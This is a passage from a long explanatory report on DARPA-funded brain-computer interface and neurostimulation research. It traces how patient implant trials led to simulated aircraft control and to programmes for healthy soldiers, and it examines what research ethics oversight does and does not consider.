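The best-known follow-up came in 2021, when Katherine Scangos and other UCSF researchers treated a woman whose severe depression had not responded to other treatments. They found a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and programmed an implant already used for epilepsy to stimulate another brain region whenever the pattern appeared. Her symptoms eased quickly, and her depression went into remission over the following months. The treatment remains experimental, and because the study had one patient and no comparison group, it cannot show how many others would respond.

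### When the trials ended

Scheuermann could no longer control the arm once the study ended. Surgeons removed her implants in October 2014, after about two and a half years. By then she had learned to shape the robot hand to pick up a variety of objects, Srikameswaran reported in *Latest Research*. Jennifer Collinger told TechNewsWorld that the researchers had planned from the beginning to limit the study's duration. Fading signals may have been one reason for the limit.

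Before the operation, Scheuermann wrote, "I fully expect to miss all of it", and added that this was not a regret. She expected the work to benefit future generations of paralyzed people and amputees. The University of Pittsburgh's *Robert Arm Study Findings Published* quotes her as saying that the study had enriched her life. Her account is good evidence that taking part was worthwhile for her, but the study gave her no lasting treatment benefit.

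It is unclear who paid for the removal, or who would have paid if a problem had appeared years later. The epilepsy patients in the memory and mood studies had a simpler situation because their doctors would remove the electrodes when the clinical work was done. Any improvement in memory ended when the stimulation stopped. The people who tried the LUKE arm at home had no surgery to reverse. Taking part does not seem to have entitled them to an arm, since the researchers asked whether they would want one "in the future".

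The longer an implant stays in, the more it matters who pays for its upkeep. A volunteer who depends on one for five years may need repairs, replacement parts or another operation after the grant ends. If the funder pays only for the research, those costs can fall to the hospital, the volunteer or an insurer that never agreed to cover them.

### Implant trials in 2025 and 2026

The line of research that gave Copeland touch is still in clinical trials. *Cortical Recording and Stimulating Array Brain-Machine Interface*, a University of Pittsburgh trial of implants that both record and stimulate, was still recruiting in May 2026, according to its registry entry. The trial tests safety and efficacy and has an estimated enrollment of 30 across two sites, according to FindATrial's *Using brain-machine interface technology to help individuals with severe paralysis control devices*. So a decade after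 DARPA presented the demonstration to President Obama, people with paralysis can get such an implant only by joining a study.

The research now includes home use. FindATrial's *How brain-computer interfaces adapt and learn during everyday use* describes a portable, battery-powered system from Pittsburgh that lets people control a computer cursor at home. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main civilian funder of US medical research, is funding the project.

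DARPA has also funded some companies' implants. Paradromics, a Texas firm, won a DARPA contract in 2017 to develop a brain implant that could carry far more data than existing ones. In November 2025 the FDA allowed the company to begin a trial in people who have lost the ability to speak.

### Would anyone else have paid?

The best argument for military funding is that DARPA paid for work that others thought too risky or unprofitable. Kamen calls advanced prosthetic arms "orphan" products because so few people need them that no company could expect to recover the cost of development. When he toured university laboratories before taking the job, he found plenty of research on brain signals but nobody building the hardware those signals would control. He thinks the public accepts the expense because it feels it owes wounded soldiers whatever it can give them.

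Conditions in the field at the time support his view. Physics Today quoted Kevin Kelley of the prosthetics company Otto Bock as saying that research on prosthetic arms was far behind research on legs. Insurers' later reluctance suggests that companies were right to doubt the market. DARPA also set FDA approval as the goal and, with help from the Army and the VA, supported one design until it was approved, which research grants seldom do.

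But advanced artificial arms were already on the market, and the most sophisticated cost $90,000 on average. DARPA was also rarely the only funder. The VA paid for the study behind the FDA's decision on the LUKE arm, and the NIH and the VA both helped fund Scheuermann's study. The engineer Dustin Tyler spent 15 years working to restore touch to amputees at Case Western Reserve University and the Cleveland VA hospital, according to the VA. A Swedish team with no connection to the US military demonstrated a mind-controlled arm with a sense of touch in 2014. None of this proves that the same advances would have come as quickly without DARPA, because most of it happened alongside DARPA's programs or after they began.

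The argument is therefore strong for the LUKE arm, where DARPA filled an engineering gap that nobody else was filling, and weaker for brain and nerve implants, where civilian agencies were already involved. It also applies more to development than to care. After the arm was approved, users still had to deal with its weight, its price and their insurers. DARPA told Tucker that its role in developing the arm was complete and that any upgrades were up to DEKA.

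## How did an implant for moving a robot arm come to fly simulated aircraft?

In 2014, Jan Scheuermann flew simulated aircraft using the same implants that had let her feed herself chocolate with a robot arm. She needed no further surgery, because the decoder turned her brain signals into a short list of numbers, which engineers can connect to almost any machine. DARPA officials said she wanted to fly, but they announced the result at a conference about war, so it is less clear whose idea the flights were and what they were for.

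### Why a decoder is easy to redirect

Scheuermann's decoder reversed the equation that relates each neuron's firing rate to the movement she intended. In its simplest form, such a decoder is:

v = W(r − r₀)

r is the list of the neurons' firing rates at a given moment, r₀ is the list of their baseline rates, and v is the intended velocity. W is a table of weights that set how much each neuron's departure from its baseline adds to the velocity in each direction.

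A toy example with invented numbers needs only two neurons. The first controls sideways movement and the second vertical movement. Each has a baseline of 10 spikes a second and a weight of 0.5. If the first neuron fires at 20 spikes a second and the second at 10, then:

- sideways velocity = 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 cm/s
- vertical velocity = 0.5 × (10 − 10) = 0 cm/s

So v is (5, 0), and a robot hand moves sideways at 5 centimeters a second. To steer an aircraft with the same brain activity, baselines and weights, an engineer can multiply the output by a gain. If the gain is, for instance, 2 degrees of roll per centimeter, the aircraft rolls at 10 degrees a second.

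Real weights don't stay accurate for long. According to Wired's *Woman Controls a Fighter Jet Sim Using Only Her Mind* (2015), the connections between neurons and movements shift from day to day as the brain gets better at new tasks, which is one reason Scheuermann's team recalibrated so often. Her weights would also be useless to anyone else, because that person's electrodes would sit among different neurons. So a medical laboratory can pass on to a military one the procedure for finding the weights, the software, and the experience of making it work, rather than the weights themselves.

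Connecting a brain to something other than a limb was not new either. According to Wired, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis had built an interface in 2006 that let a teenager with epilepsy play Space Invaders. Scheuermann had practiced with a virtual arm on a screen before she moved the robot arm.

### Scheuermann's flights

Justin Sanchez, who ran DARPA's prosthetics research, described the switch to aircraft in *After Terminator Arm, DARPA Wants Implantable Hard Drive for the Brain* (2015). The scientists asked Scheuermann to imagine steering the plane right and left, then worked out how her neural activity should connect to the rudders. Sanchez described this as finding the "functional mapping". His account suggests that the team did somewhat more than multiply the arm's output by a gain, as in the toy example, though the method was the same.

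Kryger and colleagues, who published the experiment, worked with one participant and two 96-electrode arrays. Over six sessions they varied the type of plane, the view, the control scheme, the gains and the limits on movement. They judged success qualitatively, by whether she could carry out requested maneuvers, hold a flight path and avoid dives, spins and crashes. By the end she could control a jet and a propeller plane. Fox News' *Paralyzed woman pilots F-35 fighter jet simulator using mind control* identifies the propeller plane as a single-engine Cessna. Kryger and colleagues concluded from these flights that the decoding method could control systems besides the arm.

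Flying the simulated fighter jet required less of the decoder than eating chocolate with the robot arm. The later study *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* describes the flight as using two of the arm's dimensions, with the aircraft's thrust held constant. Scheuermann had controlled seven dimensions with the arm. She reportedly flew through 10 of 11 rings, but the rings were close together along a nearly straight path, and the videos suggested that she needed more stability. She did not drop bombs or launch missiles. Wired described her "shaky flight skills" and said enemy aircraft would have quickly shot her down.

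Kryger and colleagues report, however, that she found it among the most exciting and entertaining experiments of her two years in the research. "I was out of my broken body. I was flying!" she said, in a quotation that Sanchez and Robbin Miranda included in their article for Defense Media Network.

### The announcement in 2015

Arati Prabhakar, DARPA's director, made the flight public on February 24, 2015, at the first Future of War conference, which the think tank New America and Arizona State University held in Washington. The Pittsburgh researchers had not expected her to. Their reported concern was about publication rather than military use. According to Wired, their paper was still awaiting publication, and they worried that early publicity might hurt its chances because journals dislike researchers discussing results in advance.

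DARPA officials insisted that Scheuermann was not a test pilot for mind-controlled drones. Sanchez said the work belonged to Revolutionizing Prosthetics and concerned "how to restore function after injury" and how the brain could operate devices. That is true of the program as a whole but does not explain the choice of aircraft. The F-35 is the Pentagon's most expensive weapons program, and the Cessna would have tested the decoder just as well. The most innocent explanation is that a fighter jet is more fun and gets more attention. DARPA also lists the eventual return of wounded service members to duty among the program's possible benefits, and a paralyzed pilot who flew again would fit both that aim and a medical one.

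John Donoghue, a pioneer of brain-computer interfaces at Brown University, objected for a different reason. He told Wired that he wanted to help people with neurological disorders become independent, and that the flight looked to him more like "the entertainment and video game sphere". He also disliked the release of a video without peer-reviewed research behind it. Kryger and colleagues later addressed that objection by publishing their research. Donoghue's is the best-known scientific criticism of the flight, but neither of his objections concerned weapons, the issue that most troubles critics of dual use.

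The conference organizers do not seem to have treated the flight as a military milestone. In *Reflections from the First Annual Conference on the Future of War*, Bergen, Rothenberg and colleagues (2015) drew fifteen lessons from the event. They discussed autonomous weapons and biological modifications for soldiers, and quoted Prabhakar on the end of the Cold War, but did not mention the simulator.

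Accounts differ on who had the idea. McGarry reported Prabhakar as saying that Scheuermann decided she wanted to try the F-35 simulator, and Sanchez and Miranda also described the flight as her wish. Wired wrote that the scientists "changed the game". These accounts could both be right, since a participant can be eager to fly, but someone else has to supply the simulator and spend six sessions of research time on it. Her enthusiasm shows that nobody had to push her into it, but doesn't explain why the program's managers agreed.

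Whoever suggested the flight, the engineers were interested in more than granting one patient's wish. APL's timeline of the program lists the flight as "non-anthropomorphic control", meaning control of something not shaped like a body. Pohlmeyer, Fifer and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the flights, went on to ask how well people could use brain interfaces with such systems. The question is a natural one for scientists, and the answer could help disabled people control wheelchairs and computers, but a military planner would also want to know it.

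### Three aircraft and a signal back to the brain

In September 2018, at an event for DARPA's 60th anniversary, Sanchez announced that brain signals could now command three types of simulated aircraft at once, and that signals from the aircraft could go directly into the user's brain. Defense One's *It's Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm* compared this to going from a brain joystick to a telepathic conversation with several jets about approaching threats.

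The experiments were much more modest than that. DARPA spokesman Tim Kilbride described them to The Daily Beast for *The Pentagon's Wild Plan for Mind Controlled Drones*. Between June 2016 and January 2017, Nathan Copeland, the volunteer who had felt touch through a robot hand, steered a simulated lead aircraft up, down and sideways through hoops in the center of a screen while correcting the sideways course of two unmanned support aircraft through their own hoops. Even if he steered each support aircraft separately, the decoder had to produce only four numbers, fewer than for the robot arm, so it did not have to be three times as good to handle three aircraft.

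The return signals came from a separate phase of the research, in which a participant with an implant like Copeland's received directions from a single drone. When the simulated drone detected an obstacle, the system stimulated the participant's brain to produce a sensation that prompted a turn left or right. Sanchez conflated the two experiments in saying that DARPA had "scaled it to three" with full sensory signals coming back. Going by Kilbride's account, nobody had flown three aircraft while receiving signals from all of them.

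Still, the feedback shows that engineers can redirect the sensory half of an interface as well as the motor half. Sanchez and Miranda describe another experiment in which researchers added infrared sensors to Copeland's prosthetic hand, and he felt a touch-like sensation when the hand passed over an infrared source. No healthy person can do that, so the experiment was closer to enhancement than to restoration, although Copeland was a patient.

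Specialists outside the program doubted that richer communication would come soon. Daniel Palanker, a prosthetics expert at Stanford, told The Daily Beast that a high-resolution interface able to read and write in three dimensions was "a long ways away". Juan Gilbert, who had overseen a University of Florida race between drones controlled by EEG headsets, knew of no technology that could put images in a person's brain.

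### A patient whose first wish was to fly

The strongest reason not to read a military purpose into these flights is that the man in the 2025 quadcopter study, whom researchers call T5, had said before joining a clinical trial that he wanted to control one of these small four-rotor aircraft. He was 69, and a spinal cord injury had left him with only slight, useless movements of his limbs. He hoped flying one would let him figuratively "rise up" from his bed or chair.

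*A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, by Matthew Willsey and colleagues, describes the method. T5 had two 96-channel arrays in the part of his brain that controls the hand. The decoder was a small neural network, which could capture relationships that the linear equation above would miss. Every 50 milliseconds, it took the signal strength at all 192 electrodes over the previous 150 milliseconds and output the velocities of four virtual finger movements: two for the thumb, one for the index and middle fingers together, and one for the ring and little fingers together.

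Training began with T5 trying to move his fingers in time with a hand on a screen. He then took control of the virtual fingers and moved them to targets. The researchers knew where each target was, so they assumed that any movement away from it was a mistake. They reversed the direction of those movements in the training data and retrained the network. In his last sessions of finger control, he hit 76 targets a minute and completed every trial.

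The connection to the aircraft was simple. University of Michigan Engineering's *Unprecedented level of control allows person without use of limbs to operate* (2025) quotes Willsey as saying that the network interprets what the participant intends his fingers to do, and "then we send a signal to control a virtual quadcopter". The thumb moved it forward, backward, left and right, the index and middle fingers moved it up and down, and the other two fingers turned it. The researchers set a separate gain for each movement, between 0.4 and 0.8. The only other adjustment for flying was a gentle pull toward the neutral position when a finger was within 10% of its range of motion from neutral, so that the virtual fingers did not appear to jitter when the participant meant to hold them steady.

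In one day T5 completed an obstacle course 12 times, averaging 222 seconds per run, and missed two of 168 rings. In a harder test, where rings appeared at random, he flew through 28 in ten minutes. He compared the control to playing a delicate musical instrument, often asked for more "stick time", and had the team send videos of his flights to a friend.

Nicholas Evans saw no obvious therapeutic reason for a patient to learn to fly a fighter jet with an implant, but T5's case suggests that recreation could be one. Willsey and colleagues cite a survey of people with spinal cord injuries in which 50% reported unmet needs for leisure activities and 63% for sports. T5's case also weakens Donoghue's contrast between helping patients and entertaining them. But it doesn't show that Scheuermann's managers had her enjoyment in mind, and T5 flew a virtual quadcopter around a basketball court, a different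 task from flying Scheuermann's simulated F-35.

### Military value and military intent

Scheuermann's flights support claim B, that results passed to military work, but only as far as a simulator. Going from a simulator to a useful weapon is a much bigger step. A brain interface is worth having in combat only if it works better than a pilot's hands or lets the pilot do something hands cannot, and neither Scheuermann's flights nor Copeland's tested this.

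The closest thing to a comparison between brain control and manual control weakens the military case. In an earlier experiment by LaFleur and colleagues, which Willsey and colleagues cite, people using EEG to fly a quadcopter got through 3.1 rings in four minutes, while able-bodied people using a keyboard got through 12. T5's implant did far better than EEG, but on a different course, so his results do not show whether an implant would beat a keyboard. His decoder also needed about half an hour of training on the days he flew. When the researchers tested a decoder without retraining, using the finger task, it became unreliable after 20 minutes on one day and 53 on another, which could be fatal in an aircraft.

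The evidence on intent is mixed, and most of it is later than the flights. In 2019, shortly before leaving DARPA, Sanchez said the finding was "absolutely" applicable to soldiers in combat, but that the technology was "not ready for prime time", according to CFJC Today's *DARPA's Justin Sanchez works to stay a step ahead of technological surprises* (2019). This is compatible with the 2015 denial, because a result can have military uses that nobody was pursuing when they produced it, but it doesn't confirm the denial. DARPA's managers had been talking about thought-controlled jets since the early 2000s, so the possibility probably didn't surprise them in 2014. A contract change or research protocol from that year might show who asked for the simulator and why.

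In 2018, Sanchez and Miranda wrote that DARPA's new program for wearable interfaces, aimed at able-bodied service members, was meant to end with a "defense-relevant task". They gave the example of flying an unmanned aircraft by brain signal.

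## How did the work move from patients to healthy soldiers?

DARPA publicly announced a program in 2016 to help healthy soldiers learn faster, and another in 2018 to build brain interfaces that soldiers could put on and take off like headsets. Research on patients had shown what such interfaces might do, but engineers still had to find a way to reach the brain without surgery. They have made progress, though there is no public evidence that any military routinely uses a brain-computer interface.

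### Implants as proof of concept

Scholl and colleagues' 2021 paper is still the plainest account of how research on patients can help soldiers. When a function works through an implant, they treat that as a reason to attempt it without one. In 2019, DARPA had chosen their laboratory, APL, to lead one of the teams developing a headset.

A headset can steer a drone only if the brain's movement signals contain enough information and the wearer can learn to produce those signals on demand. Scheuermann and Copeland showed that both are possible, at least in a simulator. Because they used implants, they could not show whether a device can pick up the same signals through skin and bone, which is the harder problem. Research with patients could therefore help justify a program for soldiers, even though it supplied none of the program's hardware.

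The paper is weak evidence about DARPA's intentions, though. APL paid for the research with its own money, and Scholl and colleagues wrote the paper seven years after Scheuermann's flights. They also hoped headsets would bring assistive devices to more patients, because they thought penetrating implants didn't suit long-term medical use either.

### Stimulating a nerve to speed up learning

DARPA announced Targeted Neuroplasticity Training (TNT) in March 2016 and presented it as a step beyond its work on using nerves to control artificial limbs and restore touch. TNT aimed to stimulate a nerve outside the brain, often the vagus nerve in the neck, around the time a person practices a skill. Researchers think this makes the brain release chemicals such as norepinephrine, which strengthen the connections between neurons that the practice has activated. Vagus nerve stimulation came from medicine,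 where doctors already used it to treat epilepsy and depression, and not from DARPA's prosthetics programs.

DARPA's *TNT Researchers Set Out to Advance Pace and Effectiveness of Cognitive Skills* (2017) describes eight projects at seven institutions. DARPA said the TNT program differed from its earlier neurotechnology work by "seeking not to restore lost function but to advance capabilities in healthy individuals". It wanted people to learn or perform at least 30% better than with ordinary training. Arizona State University planned to test volunteers who were practicing marksmanship or studying surveillance, Wright State University planned to work with trainee intelligence analysts, and several other teams chose foreign languages as the skill to test.

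DARPA's account was candid about Targeted Neuroplasticity Training (TNT) but wrong about the agency's earlier work. Augmented Cognition and the sleep research of the early 2000s had also been for healthy troops. DARPA had either forgotten these enhancement programs or preferred to describe its past work as healing.

The results of TNT and related research are mixed. Miyatsu, Oviedo and colleagues (2023), in *Transcutaneous Cervical Vagus Nerve Stimulation Enhances Second-Language Vocabulary Acquisition*, report TNT experiments at the Defense Language Institute, where students may have to learn 30 new words a day. Stimulating the vagus nerve through the ear did not help 61 people learn Mandarin or Farsi vocabulary. In a second experiment, with 36 people learning Arabic, those stimulated through the neck recalled more words than those who used a sham device, and still did a day later. They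 also felt less tired and more focused.

*Transcutaneous cervical vagus nerve stimulation (tcVNS) does not enhance learning and memory* (Ravestein, Hendrikse and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch team's attempt to repeat an Air Force study in which neck stimulation had helped people learn to find vehicles in radar images. The team trained 34 people for four days and tested them for up to two months afterward. Everyone improved, but stimulation made no difference. The team had used a stronger current than the Air Force, averaging 26 on the device's 40-point scale instead of 18, and people who received more current were slightly worse at finding targets. Too much stimulation may cancel the benefit. But the researchers looked for this explanation only after the experiment had failed, and they could not directly check whether they had activated the vagus nerve.

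The most realistic test took place during an Air Force course for people learning to analyze live video. In *Non-Invasive Transcutaneous Vagal Nerve Stimulation Enhances Mood, Task Performance, and Learning*, McIntire, O'Maille and colleagues (2025) gave 39 trainees real stimulation and 31 a sham device. Instructors gave the stimulated group higher marks for producing intelligence reports from video. That group also reported more energy and less distress, and did better on two other tasks on the first day only. The researchers compared the groups on many measures, so chance could explain some of these differences.

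DARPA marks the work as complete on *TNT*, its summary page for the program, but doesn't state whether any team reached the 30% target. The better studies suggest that neck stimulation can help some people with some tasks, and that nobody yet knows how to make it work reliably.

### A brain interface without surgery

DARPA announced Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) in March 2018. DARPA's *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018) credits implants with helping patients but describes them as "not appropriate for able-bodied people". DARPA would consider only technologies that healthy people might eventually use.

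DARPA wanted a portable device that would work from outside the skull with close to an implant's performance. It had to read from and write to 16 separate channels in 16 cubic millimeters of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds, an average of one channel per cubic millimeter. The optical scans of blood flow that Scholl and colleagues describe are far too slow for this, and the regions they can distinguish are about one cubic centimeter, a thousand times as large.

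DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) lists the six teams and their plans:

| Team | How it would read from the brain | How it would write to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Battelle | Tiny particles near neurons turn electrical signals into magnetic ones | The same particles work in reverse |
| Carnegie Mellon | Light guided by ultrasound | Overlapping electric fields |
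| APL | Light that detects movement in brain tissue | None |
| PARC | None | Ultrasound combined with magnetic fields |
| Rice | Scattered light | Magnetic fields, after making neurons sensitive to them |
| Teledyne | Small magnetic sensors | Focused ultrasound |

The Battelle and Rice designs were "minutely invasive". Battelle's, for example, required putting particles into the brain, though without an operation.

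DARPA named drone swarms and active cyber defense among the possible uses of N3. Al Emondi, who managed the program, argued that unmanned systems, AI and cyber operations might make future conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing tools. He said a brain interface could let commanders "remain meaningfully involved". This argument is only partly convincing. An interface might save the fraction of a second it takes to press a button, but a commander choosing between targets spends most of the time understanding the situation and deciding. N3 would have helped with that only if it could also deliver information faster than a screen, which is much harder than decoding a movement.

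Patients were still part of DARPA's case, but they now came second. In 2004 DARPA promised that injured veterans would benefit first. In 2019 it said that the military's mainly able-bodied population needed interfaces that didn't require surgery, then added that similar technology "could greatly benefit clinical populations as well".

The demonstration on a military task was due after four years. DARPA lists the program as complete, but its summary gives the targets without any results. The best evidence of its results is in the documents for a newer program, Firefox. They describe an optical system that can detect neurons firing in a person's brain from outside the head, but only through one channel and without sending anything back. If that system came from N3, as seems likely, it was a scientific success but fell far short of the 16-channel target.

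### Reading neurons with light

The link between N3 and Firefox is inferred from the technology. In *Firefox Proposers Day* (2026), a notice for potential contractors, DARPA says it recently funded an optical system that used a fiber placed on the scalp to detect a small group of neurons firing in the human cortex. DARPA attributes the system only to "prior investments" and does not name N3, but the method closely resembles the one APL proposed for that program.

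The method relies on the fact that a neuron's membrane moves very slightly when the neuron fires. Researchers shine near-infrared light into the head. Tissue scatters most of it, but a small part returns in an orderly enough state for them to compare it with a reference beam. If the tissue has moved by a distance d toward or away from the source, the light's path has changed by 2d, and its phase, or position in the wave cycle, has shifted by:

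Δφ = 4πnd/λ

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and n is the refractive index of the tissue, about 1.4. DARPA's light source has a wavelength of 1,310 nanometers, so a movement of 10 nanometers, about one ten-thousandth of the width of a human hair, would shift the phase by 0.13 radians, or nearly 8 degrees, which an instrument can detect. But blood flow, heartbeat and breathing also move the brain, so the neurons' movement is difficult to separate from everything else.

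In 2021, Scholl and colleagues acknowledged that scientists disagreed about which biological process produced the optical signal, and that some experiments had failed to find it. They had not yet tested their own holographic system on people, so a recording from a human cortex five years later is a real advance.

Firefox is meant to turn this single channel into many. DARPA plans a 36-month program in which some teams would work on steering the light beam across different parts of the brain. Others would develop analog processors, because the system already produces data faster than conventional digital computers can handle. The teams would not need neuroscience experience, and DARPA does not expect them to experiment on animals or people. An independent partner would test their components.

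DARPA changed the exact goals within weeks. Its first notice, quoted in The Sociable's *DARPA 'Firefox' to advance brain-computer interface speed, scale & performance* (2026), aimed for 100 channels, a spatial resolution of 50 microns and a temporal resolution of 100 microseconds, which is 500 times finer than the N3 target. In the amended notice, DARPA dropped these numbers and called for a "high-channel" interface able to distinguish single neurons. DARPA was still planning the full solicitation, so the terms could change again.

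DARPA's stated aim for Firefox is to replace surgical implants. It named neither a military use nor a disease in the amended notice or its program summary. The program's name is weak evidence of a military use, though The Sociable pointed out that *Firefox* is also a 1982 film about a fighter jet with thought-controlled weapons. A better reason to expect military use is that, as DARPA argued when it launched N3, healthy soldiers are the people who most clearly need an alternative to surgery, although patients would benefit from one too.

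### A better three hours of sleep

Research on tired soldiers also continues. DARPA's *Reengineering Enabling Sleep Transitions in Operationally Restrictive Environments (RESTORE)* (2025), published in April, sets out the terms of a new program. Teams are to use electric current, ultrasound, sound, light or other methods to control the stages of sleep, so that people benefit more from a short night's sleep. They must recruit healthy sleepers, limit them to three hours of sleep a night for three to seven days, and improve their scores by 25% on tests of attention, task switching and processing speed.

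DARPA justifies the program by the lack of sleep in combat, when service members often get less than three hours. The drugs that doctors prescribe to help them sleep or stay awake can impair thinking and lead to misuse. The program is to last 24 months, and DARPA told applicants to assume a January 2026 start, so final results are not due until about the end of 2027.

RESTORE uses medical language even though its participants are not patients. DARPA wants to "repair disrupted sleep architectures" in people who have no sleep disorder and whose sleep the researchers themselves will disrupt. The medical label is as debatable as it was for the sleepless SEAL, but DARPA explains the military purpose in the same document, so the word "restore" is unlikely to mislead readers.

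DARPA is also planning for research on soldiers to produce treatments for patients. In a 2026 call listed on Govly, a website that tracks government contracts, it asks small companies to develop sleep technology. The products must suit both military users and commercial ones, such as people receiving therapy for sleep disorders. Scheuermann's work went the other way, from a robotic arm to a simulated jet.

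### What this openness does to the charge of concealment

For TNT, N3 and RESTORE, claim A is settled. DARPA wanted better performance from healthy soldiers and said so when it offered the money, so it did not use patients to hide the military purpose of these programs. It also brought in outside ethics advisers for TNT and N3. Firefox is less clear, but its notice to optical engineers makes no humanitarian promise either, so it gives little reason to suspect a cover story.

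The charge can hold only for the earlier research on patients. DARPA announced N3 more than three years after Scheuermann's last flights and more than a year after Copeland steered three simulated aircraft. Its openness about N3 in 2018 doesn't show what it had told either of them, or the people who approved those experiments. A plan from before 2014 to use patients' results to design headsets for soldiers would support the charge. Without one, the engineers may have just seen a new use for results they already had.

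Some people were also more likely than others to see what DARPA disclosed. A company bidding for N3 funding would have read about drone swarms, while someone who followed only the news about prosthetic arms could easily have missed N3. The public may therefore not have understood DARPA's work well, but this isn't evidence that DARPA concealed anything.

### What soldiers use today

Kamieński (2026), in *All Too Quiet on the Western Neuroenhancement Front*, writes that neuroenhancement "has not yet advanced to military applications". He has a reason to stress the delay because he wants the United States to move faster, but Mantellassi and Madziwa also say that most of the research is in laboratories. Kamieński's example is a helmet with built-in ultrasound. Engineers on a DARPA-funded project had built a prototype by 2010, but the helmet never went into development.

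Brain monitoring is also at the research stage. According to *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026), the Air Force has a $1.2 million project with the company Neurable to study whether headphones fitted with electrodes can track service members' mental fitness.

The closest thing to an exception is TAC-STIM, a handheld device that stimulates the vagus nerve through the neck. Its manufacturer, electroCore, also makes gammaCore, which treats cluster headaches and is the device that helped the Arabic students. By May 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory had developed a "military-grade" neck stimulator, which an airman tried before a flight simulator session (Eldridge, 2023, photo caption). A year later, electroCore (2024) launched an upgraded TAC-STIM "exclusively for active-duty military use".

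BriefGlance's *electroCore's Fatigue-Fighting Tech Advances in National Safety Challenge* describes TAC-STIM as deployed across several branches of the US military, but the sales are too small for routine use. They fell from about $1.2 million in 2024 to $422,000 in 2025, according to electroCore (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 they were just $42,000, while the company's US prescription sales, which come from treating patients, were $7.4 million (electroCore). Much of the growth in prescription sales came from the VA. Units may still be using devices they bought earlier, but no service seems to be buying TAC-STIM as standard equipment.

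TAC-STIM is nevertheless a better-documented case of a medical technology becoming a military product than any that came from brain implants. It also fits the usual criticism of DARPA poorly. A private company sold the headache treatment, and the military researchers who tested the technology on healthy people said they wanted better performance. The case shows that a medical technology can be turned to military use without a humanitarian defense program to disguise the change.

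Mixed research results probably explain much of the delay in adopting brain stimulators. Kamieński notes that one review found that electrical stimulation improves working memory, while another found no effect. For some skills, stimulation helps beginners but not experts, which would make it least useful to the elite troops who have shown the most interest. In one study of active-duty soldiers, it improved attention, reaction time and accuracy but also made them take more risks. Drugs remain the established alternative. Some US aircrews still have access to stimulants, and in 2017 modafinil replaced the amphetamine they had been using.

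### China as a reason to hurry

Advocates of faster US work often point to China. *Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025), a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that "delay is decline" and says that Chinese institutions, including the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, are reportedly pursuing brain-computer interfaces and EEG monitoring for soldiers. The US Commerce Department had already restricted exports to the academy and 11 of its research institutes in December 2021, citing military uses of biotechnology that included "purported brain-control weaponry". The department did not publish evidence that such a weapon existed.

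China pursues medical and non-medical uses side by side, much as the United States does. Kamieński writes that the China Brain Project, launched in 2016, includes dual-use neurotechnology, and that a parallel military project seeks applications in warfare. In February 2024, China's science ministry released ethics guidelines for BCI research. They cover medical work but also allow non-medical uses, such as regulating attention, sleep and memory, under strict regulation and where the benefits are clear. These uses are close to the aims of TNT and RESTORE. It is unknown how far the guidelines restrain military laboratories.

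Davis and colleagues argue that looser ethical standards let China move faster. Their main example is the scientist who edited the genes of human embryos in 2018. His work has little to do with brain interfaces, and they acknowledge that the Chinese government condemned him. The example may show weak oversight, but it doesn't show that China is ahead in neurotechnology.

Kamieński is more careful about the evidence. He thinks China's programs have probably not reached deployment, but argues that the uncertainty "itself justifies sustained Western engagement". Waiting for proof could leave a country unprepared, but by this argument, both evidence of Chinese success and the lack of it justify more research. The uncertainty is a good reason to watch Chinese research and learn how to defend against it, but the case for giving stimulators to American soldiers has to depend on whether the devices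 work.

Besides more money, Davis and colleagues propose a White House initiative to ensure that "military needs guide civilian research" and that the US military rapidly adapts civilian discoveries. They would pair it with ethical limits agreed with allies. The core of the plan still resembles China's policy of "civil-military fusion", which they criticize and under which officials quickly assess civilian breakthroughs for military use. If the United States adopted their plan, moving results from medicine to the military would become a stated goal of the government's civilian research.

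## What did oversight examine, and what did it leave out?

A university ethics board, the Defense Department and the FDA must all approve a DARPA-funded study before researchers can test an experimental brain implant in a volunteer. These reviewers can stop a study that is too dangerous or misleads its volunteers. None of them is required to consider what the military might later do with the results. DARPA's ethics advisers and Congress can consider this, but the advisers seem to have no power to stop anything, and Congress rarely looks at single experiments.

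| Who decides | What they examine | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Risks to participants, expected benefits, consent | The study |
| Defense Department research official | Whether the study meets the department's rules on human subjects | The study and its funding |
| FDA | Whether the device is safe enough to test | Use of the device in people |
| DARPA's ethics advisers | Ethical, legal and social implications, including military use | Nothing, as far as DARPA has described their role |
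| Congress | Anything it chooses | A program's funding |

### The clause on long-range effects

University boards work under the Common Rule, regulations that most federal agencies funding research on people have adopted in nearly identical form. Before approving a study, a board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks to participants, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that participants will give informed consent. The board can reject the study, demand changes, or suspend the work later if someone suffers unexpected serious harm.

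Federal research regulations limit the risks a review board may count. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the health department's version, published in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a board should not count the "possible long-range effects" of using what a study teaches among the risks it is responsible for weighing. The only example given is the effect of research on public policy. The Defense Department's version, section 219.111(a)(2) of Title 32 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), contains the same sentence, so the limit also applies to boards reviewing defense research.

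A board member who thought a better decoder might one day help pilots fly armed drones should therefore leave that possibility out of the decision. The Common Rule doesn't require anyone else to consider it either. University officials may further review and reject a study the board has approved, so they could examine end use.

The limit is also lopsided, because in practice a board can credit a study for the future patients it may help but should not count the future harm the same knowledge may do. Boards must weigh "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result", and it is hard to judge the importance of a brain-controlled arm without thinking about the people who might someday use one.

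There are good reasons for keeping such questions away from ethics boards. Their members are not well equipped to predict how weapons will develop, and if they could reject research for its social consequences, they might block studies whose findings they disliked. Decoders are also so general that someone could imagine a military use for almost any of them. But these are reasons to give the questions to a different reviewer, and the Common Rule doesn't name one.

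SACHRP, a committee that advises the health secretary on research protections, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards try to reduce research-related risks to anyone living who is likely to be exposed to them, not only participants. This would cover, for example, a relative who helps a volunteer use an experimental device at home. It would be hard to extend the recommendation to someone a brain-controlled drone might injure 20 years later, because that injury would come from applying the knowledge gained, which the clause excludes.

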